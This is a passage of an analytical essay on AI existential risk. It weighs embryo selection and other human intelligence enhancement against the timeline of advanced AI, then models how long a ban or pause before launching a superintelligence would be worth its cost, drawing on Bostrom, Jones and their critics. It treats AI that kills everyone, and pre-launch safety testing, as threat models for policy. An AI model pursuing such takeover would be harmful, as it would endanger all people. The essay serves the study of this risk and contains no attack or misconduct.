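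Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, recall the philosopher John Harris's objection that the proposal to wait would delay life-saving discoveries. They add that it would delay moral enhancement too, because that also depends on scientific progress. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, similarly argues that Persson and Savulescu exaggerate the risks of cognitive enhancement and undervalue its benefits. An Oxford blog post, *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014), argues that if people are as morally defective as proponents of moral enhancement claim, people's policies for improving one another will be defective too.

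These replies are strong objections to a general rule that morality must come first. They are weaker against the original worry, which applies even to a small team of kind geniuses because other people can use what the team discovers. That worry would matter least if the team worked only on alignment and most if its members also sped up biological research.

### Choosing among ten embryos

Most serious proposals to raise human intelligence start with genes rather than training like that of the mentats in *Dune*. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A clinic can read each embryo's DNA and add up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to get a polygenic score, a rough prediction of a trait such as height or IQ. The parents then choose which embryo to implant.

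In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much this could achieve. The expected gain over an average embryo is

gain = *k* × 7.5 × *r*

Here *k* is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a group exceeds its average, and 7.5 IQ points is the standard deviation they assumed for genetic differences between embryos of the same parents. Their own figures assumed perfect prediction. Including *r*, the correlation between predicted and true genetic values, allows for imperfect prediction.

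| Embryos | *k* | Gain if *r* = 1 | Gain if *r* = 0.5 | Gain if *r* = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 12.2 | 5.3 |

Real predictors have done much worse than a perfect one. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selection with the scores then available would gain about 2.5 IQ points. They also found that in large families with grown children, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest. Scores partly reflect the homes people grow up in, which siblings share, so they tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers.

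Predictors have since improved. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was advertising a gain of more than six IQ points. That is plausible with a better predictor and many embryos to choose from, but it will be years before anyone can check by testing adults who were selected this way as embryos.

Even a small rise in average IQ would increase the number of exceptional people. About 135 of every 100,000 people have an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 2.5 points, there would be about 230, and if it rose by 11.5, almost 1,300. That could help science considerably if very many parents took part, but it wouldn't make it possible to produce people smarter than Einstein at will.

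Proposals for much larger gains rely on repeating the selection before anyone is born. Scientists would take cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing one embryo in ten would add up to 65 IQ points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten. Researchers have made eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice, but not yet usable ones in humans. The genetic predictions come from studies of ordinary people, and *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* points out that nobody has data on genomes so far outside the normal range. Variants that are harmless individually might be harmful in combination.

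### A treaty against altering the species

Some people would forbid much of this. In 2002 the legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a treaty to preserve the human species. Countries would outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one with deliberately altered inheritable genes. They feared that such work would eventually create a separate, "posthuman" species that might regard ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first. The scholars therefore described species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction.

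The argument depends on the two groups being separate and hostile, and nothing now possible would make them so. Enhanced children would grow up in ordinary families and could have children with anyone. Even perfect selection among ten embryos would gain roughly 12 IQ points, about the average difference between siblings, which seldom makes them enemies. On the other hand, people have committed genocide over much smaller biological differences, or none. The fear looks more reasonable for gains of 100 points than for gains of ten. The draft would have allowed embryo selection, since choosing an embryo doesn't change its genes, so repeated selection might legally produce the feared result.

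Countries never adopted the treaty, but many have made similar rules on their own. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of which allowed exceptions. After a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had started such a pregnancy, eighteen scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium. One of them was Paul Berg, who in 1974 had called for the pause in recombinant DNA research. In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, saying the technique was still unsafe and had no good medical use.

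In November 2025, however, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, a company researching embryo editing, had raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI. The company said it aimed to prevent inherited diseases and would first establish whether editing was safe.

A single edit may prevent a disease caused by one gene, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants. If an average edit added 0.2 points, a gain of 15 points would take 75 edits. If each edit had a 99 percent chance of going right, fewer than half of the embryos would have all 75 correct. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause higher intelligence, not just which ones correlate with it.

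Governments have done nearly the reverse of what Yudkowsky and Soares want. Dozens forbid heritable editing of human genes, and none forbids building more intelligent machines.

### The forty-year wait

A child whose parents choose an embryo in December 2026 will be born in the autumn of 2027 and could be a researcher by about 2050. A commenter on the forum post *New cause area human intelligence amplification* objects that if machines reach human level within 15 years, the enhanced researchers will arrive too late.

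Stronger methods take even longer. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* estimates that repeated selection on a large scale would need another 15 to 30 years of development. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up and some more years to solve anything, for a total of 40 to 50 years. The method available now would produce slightly more intelligent researchers around 2050, while repeated selection might produce the researchers Yudkowsky and Soares want around 2070.

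A ban on advanced AI would have to last that long:

| Yearly chance that the ban fails | Chance that it lasts 24 years | Chance that it lasts 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 64% |
| 3% | 48% | 25% |
| 5% | 29% | 10% |

A compute cap would stop being effective much sooner. The cap in the earlier example lasts 3.9 years. For it to last 24 years, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow by about 33 percent a year instead of sixfold, and for it to last 45 years, by about 17 percent. Slowing progress that much would require a very effective ban on research.

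Differential development also cannot close a gap this wide through small changes in pace. If superintelligence is five years away and strongly enhanced researchers are 45 years away, AI research would have to slow to a ninth of its speed for both to arrive at the same time.

Supporters have two fair replies. The first is that nobody knows the dates. The forum post argues that even getting enhanced researchers ten years earlier, on a horizon of 40 to 50 years, would meaningfully reduce the risk. The second is that a ban might come, and people would then regret not having started. Both are arguments for funding the biology as insurance, which can be worthwhile even if the plan is unlikely to work, as long as it costs little compared with what is at stake. However, they give little reason to expect the biology to arrive in time.

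The enhanced people might also bring human-level AI sooner. Understanding the brain well enough to improve it greatly may be enough to copy its methods in a computer, which would produce the machine the ban was meant to delay. The critic of the biological plan therefore thinks enhanced humans would come well before human-level AI in only a narrow range of futures.

### Faster routes

Raising the intelligence of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. In a comment on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, the founder of a gene-editing company describes working on adults for this reason, and reports slow but significant progress in making many edits at once. The founder still thinks the most likely way to solve alignment is for intelligent people to work on it now.

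Medicine is still far from such a treatment. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene editor they had designed for his mutation. The editor made one kind of correction in the liver, one of the easiest organs to reach. An adult's brain has about 86 billion neurons behind a barrier that keeps most drugs out, and many of the variants that affect intelligence may have their effect before birth.

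Brain-computer interfaces already work in people, but only to replace lost abilities. In 2024 the first person to receive a Neuralink implant moved a cursor at about 8 bits per second, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. The same year, doctors in California reported that an implant let a man with motor neurone disease speak through a computer at about 32 words a minute, a fifth of normal conversational speed. Vinge had hoped for 100 bits per second for stroke patients and perhaps a million through the optic nerve. He also warned that adding a new fast connection to the brain would be far harder than plugging into an existing one.

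A faster connection between brain and computer might not make anyone more intelligent. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in around a billion. If they are right, the bottleneck is in the brain itself, and a faster connection would not speed up its thinking.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) counts merging with machines among the most promising medium-term responses, on the idea that people who merged with AI could keep up with it. But merging requires advanced AI, so people can't easily pursue it while a ban forbids that AI. Nielsen adds that brain interfaces and other ways of augmenting people might help against a rogue machine but also create new dangers of misuse.

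Ordinary software is the quickest form of intelligence amplification, though Vinge said its developers often failed to recognise it as such. A mathematician using a 2026 AI model can already prove things that no unaided colleague could, without surgery or a twenty-year wait. Under a ban like the one in the draft treaty of 2025, researchers could still use existing models to work on alignment, although Yudkowsky and Soares would object that nobody could trust the answers.

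## How long a delay would be worth its cost

If strongly enhanced researchers won't be ready until around 2070, roughly 3 billion of the people alive in 2026 will die before those researchers can help finish a superintelligence. Some of those people might have lived much longer if a safe superintelligence had come sooner and cured what killed them.

Waiting also leaves everyone exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, and a delay meant to be temporary could lead to permanent stagnation. A delay may lower the risk of disaster when somebody launches the machine, but only if people use the time to make it safer. How long to wait depends on how fast that risk falls and on whose lives count.

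### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by arguing that delay wastes potential lives, because stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people. On those assumptions, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If simulated minds count too, the loss is about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

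Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, although they seem to favor maximum haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades removes a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction removes all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years. Someone who counts every possible future life equally should therefore accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

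The figure assumes that the delay itself is harmless. If other causes carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, ten years of waiting would cancel out a one-percentage-point reduction in risk. The figure also assumes that a life in a million years matters as much as one today. Bostrom thought his general conclusion could hold even with some discounting of the future, but the estimate of ten million years depends on not discounting. If each year's delay makes the future worth 1 percent less, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about one year.

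Many people don't think they owe anything to people who may never exist. Bostrom therefore also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which obligations are mainly to those who are alive or will be born anyway. If nobody now alive could live long enough to see the distant future, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a terrible disaster but one comparable in scale to poverty or disease. If some of them could live that long, perhaps because of a singularity like Vinge's, they could lose a vast future either by extinction or by dying of old age first. Someone who holds this view therefore has to balance speed against safety, while someone who counts all future lives should always choose safety.

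### If only people now alive count

Bostrom (2026) quantified that balance 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people already die every day.

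He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that after a successful launch everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with risk *x* raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. This limit is high mainly because the assumed lives are so long. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to the current 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

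When people can also choose to launch later, the best wait in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *p* is the risk of a launch today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best wait is zero. Some of Bostrom's results are these:

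| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years in the top right corner. A reader who recalculated the table found the misprint, and the formula does give 31.4.)

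Long waits are mostly best when progress in reducing the risk is moderate, because very fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes it hardly worthwhile. If the risk never falls, the best choice in the model is to launch at once even when the risk is 95 percent, because a 5 percent chance of 1,400 years of life is worth 70 years on average. Amodei's hope that a delay of a year or two would greatly reduce the risk corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

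Bostrom also tried assuming that people care less about distant years, that life after the launch is twice as good, and that people dislike gambling with their lives. These assumptions changed the waits but seldom turned a moderate wait into a very long one. With all three, a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year justifies waiting about 13 months instead of 8.

The death rate matters more than he suggests. If people have an average of 40 years left, a constant death rate would be 2.5 percent a year, and 22 percent of people would die within ten years. But most people are fairly young, and the current 170,000 deaths a day add up to only about 8 percent in ten years. Using the lower rate in the formula lengthens the wait from eight months to about ten years.

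### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a launch today has a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, that the risk halves with every five years of delay, and that 0.8 percent of present people die each year. The share of them who reach a good outcome after a delay of *t* years is

share = e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*)

where *m* is the death rate and *P* is the launch risk by then. Another year of waiting lowers the risk by about *kP*, where *k* is the rate at which the risk falls (here ln 2 / 5, or 0.139 a year). It also costs the lives of a fraction *m* of the people who would otherwise have reached the good outcome. The best moment to launch is when the two balance:

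*kP* = *m*(1 − *P*)

This happens when the risk has fallen to about 5.5 percent, after 9.4 years.

Someone who counts all future generations would ignore individual deaths, since other people will be born, and count only the chance that humanity dies out during the delay. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is about 24 years.

| Delay | Launch risk | Share of present people who reach a good outcome | Chance that humanity reaches it |
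|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 years | 10% | 86.5% | 89.6% |
| 10 years | 5% | 87.7% | 94.1% |
| 15 years | 2.5% | 86.5% | 96.0% |
| 25 years | 0.6% | 81.4% | 96.9% |
| 50 years | 0.02% | 67.0% | 95.1% |

For people alive today, a 5-year delay is as good as a 15-year one, and both are nearly as good as the optimal delay. Most of the benefit comes early, when the risk is high and each halving reduces it by a large amount.

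It matters far more whether the delay lowers the risk at all. If it doesn't, *k* is zero, so the left side of the equation is zero and the best delay is zero on both views. Even if the risk does fall, no delay is worthwhile for present people if the risk takes longer than about 22 years to halve. A delay caused by a war that destroys chip factories and laboratories, or by a ban that stops safety research along with everything else, could easily lower the risk too slowly or not at all.

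The starting risk that AI kills everyone matters too, though less than the debate about it suggests. At 50 percent the best wait for present people is 16 years, and at 90 percent it is 20, so people who disagree about which figure is right may still want delays of similar length. At 5 percent the best wait is zero, because the risk is already too low for waiting to be worthwhile.

More funding can partly replace a longer delay. If it made the risk halve every two and a half years instead of every five, the best delay would shrink to about seven years, and 92 percent of people alive today would reach a good outcome instead of 88 percent.

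### Waiting early or waiting late

Bostrom thinks safety research will speed up once developers have a system that is ready to become a superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. In a more detailed model, he assumes that from that point the risk falls by 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. Under these assumptions, the best policy is usually to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

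If the assumption is right, it is an argument against long early delays. But the results depend heavily on where Bostrom set the boundaries between his phases. Of the 56 waits he lists for eight versions of the schedule, nearly half are exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which is when the first two phases end. Nobody has data from which to set those dates.

The plan also has the same weakness as Amodei's case for waiting until models are worth studying. In both, the developer would have to stop when continuing is most tempting.

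### What the critics said

Many commenters disliked *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when Bostrom posted it on LessWrong. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected that the calculation counts only the length and quality of people's own lives, while ordinary people also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He expected readers to quote the paper as a case for acceleration and leave out its restrictions.

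He may have been right about that. A few days later, Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a better view, so its implications were worth working out. He pointed out that concern for relatives can be a reason both for and against delay, since people have parents as well as children. He also thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better.

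Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the view to that of a sociopath who would kill anybody to avoid dying. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Bostrom replied that governments already give much less weight to people in the distant future than to their present citizens. That is true, but as Habryka answered, caring less about future people is very different from not minding if none exist.

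In the most useful reply, one reader recalculated the best delay by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, and people who waited that long could still expect about 1,000 years of life. The short delays therefore depend on giving future generations almost no weight, which few people do.

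Others objected to what the model leaves out. One commenter thought the people controlling an obedient superintelligence might keep everyone else in inescapable servitude, which could be worse than death. If so, a launch could go badly without killing anyone, and some of the extra years in the model would not be worth having. Another asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance that ordinary medicine will greatly extend life first. Bostrom accepts that this would change the answer, and writes that a launch in 50 years might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years.

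### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones models an advanced AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a yearly chance of killing everyone. In his model, society should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, and the multiple rises as people get richer.

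At a risk of 1 percent a year, the limit is 10/1, or ten times. The time it takes to reach that limit depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If doubling a person's income always adds the same amount of well-being, it takes 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer, and the chance that everyone has died is one in three. If well-being has a ceiling, which Jones considers more realistic, it takes about four and a half years or less, with a total risk of at most 4 percent. At a risk of 2 percent a year, the limit is only five times, so society should stop at once in every case.

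His second model has a single risk at the start, and he calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| How fast extra money loses its value | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (*γ* = 1.01, a very high ceiling on well-being) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

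(Economists use *γ* to measure how sharply the value of extra money falls as a person gets richer.) The middle column shows an economic singularity. If well-being had no ceiling, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for it. In the lower two rows it justifies surprisingly little risk, because someone near the ceiling gains little from infinite wealth. Longer life can justify more, because it adds years of life, which are what extinction takes away. Unless the ceiling is very high, then, the case for taking a large risk in Jones's model, as in Bostrom's, rests on AI curing disease and ageing, and hardly at all on it making people rich.

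When Jones gives more weight to the future and assumes that the death rate halves, he finds that society should accept a risk of more than 90 percent. In *Astronomical Waste*, by contrast, caring about the future favours caution. The results differ because Jones compares using AI now with never using it, so refusing means that every later generation lives a shorter life. Most of the argument for accepting such a high risk disappears if people can have the same benefits twenty years later at a lower risk. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced, and that his calculations apply once it can't.

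*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to the choice of how long to pause. A correction in August 2025 reported an error in the code and found that, contrary to the original result, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

Both Jones and Bostrom treat a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each person's risk is the same in both cases. But humanity recovers if only 10 percent die, and most people would probably think that makes an enormous difference. Jones acknowledges that this feeling could justify more caution.

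*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US policymakers put on a life. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per person. In most cases Jones considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations don't count. The average in his simulations was 8 percent of GDP, which he called "stunning", according to the Indian newspaper DT Next. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent from Covid-19.

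### When a delay becomes stagnation

Bostrom's definition of an existential risk has always covered extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically limits what humanity could become, so a ban that never ended would qualify. In the 2026 paper, he lists such a ban among the ways a pause could go wrong, along with a pause that comes too early and discredits later ones, and a national security exemption that moves AI research into the military.

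He describes two ways a temporary delay could become permanent without anyone choosing it. First, people give far more weight to a danger today than to one next year, so whenever the launch date arrives, they may decide to wait a little longer. Second, the people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting another decade will suit them, and by the time they grow old, younger people will have replaced them.

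In the worked example, if each year of waiting adds a 0.5 percent chance that the delay becomes permanent, someone who counts all future generations should wait about 11 years instead of 24.

But most bans would probably end eventually. If a ban has only a 0.1 percent chance of ending in any year, its chance of lasting ten thousand years is about 1 in 22,000, and ten thousand years is short by the standards of *Astronomical Waste*. The danger with most bans is that humanity dies of something else before the ban ends. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, it reaches 63 percent over a thousand years. A ban is most likely to be permanent if it has an enforcer that nobody can remove, such as a world dictatorship or a guardian machine.

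For people alive now the matter is much simpler. A ban that lasts a century might as well be permanent.

### Who may decide for everyone

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. People cannot refuse a superintelligence that somebody else launches the way a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström admits that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a permanent ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed in exchange for a thousand years of life.

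Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. This is reasonable, but it leaves the choice with whoever holds the technology, currently a few companies and governments.

The best length of delay also differs from person to person. In the worked example, anyone whose yearly chance of dying is above about 3.5 percent would do best with no delay. People in rich countries reach that level at around eighty. A 20-year-old, whose yearly chance averages perhaps 0.1 percent over the next few decades, would do best to wait about 24 years. Bostrom adds that the poor have less to lose and more to gain, so anyone who gives priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch. He doesn't explore the possibility that poor people might not share in the benefits.

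A delay, like a launch, is imposed on people who haven't agreed to it, including those who will die during it. If launching requires consent, then so does delaying. But a majority that regrets a delay can end it, though too late for some, while nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. This seems a good reason to ask for broader agreement before a launch than before a short pause. No existing institution could poll the whole world, and future generations couldn't vote in any case.

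### How a delay would end

How a delay ends depends partly on who imposed it. A leading company that pauses alone must resume work or lose its lead when a rival catches up. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it can't last too long, but it may be far too short for the same reason. A government's ban can last longer, and he thinks it is more likely to outlive its purpose if it grew out of a popular movement against AI than if officials adopted it for technical reasons. Under a worldwide ban, no rival can force the delay to end, so the rules for ending it matter most in this case.

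A fixed date is the simplest rule, but it doesn't account for what people learn during the wait. Goertzel's limit of 200 years is a poor choice because everyone now alive would be dead by then, and a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction from other causes would have added up to 18 percent, nearly as much as the 20 percent risk of launching immediately.

The equation in the worked example suggests a better rule. People should keep waiting as long as another year is likely to reduce the launch risk enough to outweigh the harm of waiting. With the figures for present people, they would stop when another year was likely to reduce the risk by less than about three-quarters of a percentage point. The delay could end either because the machine had become safe enough or because research had stopped making it safer. In the second case the remaining risk might still be high, and someone who cares about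 future generations would want to look for a better line of research before giving up.

Nobody can measure the launch risk that precisely. Bostrom models a series of safety tests in which a system with a 30 percent risk fails each test 30 percent of the time. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Even so, the best policy in his model is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, so a launch date fixed in advance would be worse. The policy works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

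A treaty also has to specify what happens when its members can't agree. If the ban lapses unless they renew it, one government can bring about a launch that nearly everyone thinks is too dangerous. If the ban continues unless they lift it, one government can prolong it indefinitely. A deadlock of a few years under the second rule would lead to many deaths, but people could still correct it. The second rule is therefore safer for a delay of ten or twenty years, provided that the treaty requires a fresh vote every year or two and that no single member can block the end of the ban indefinitely.
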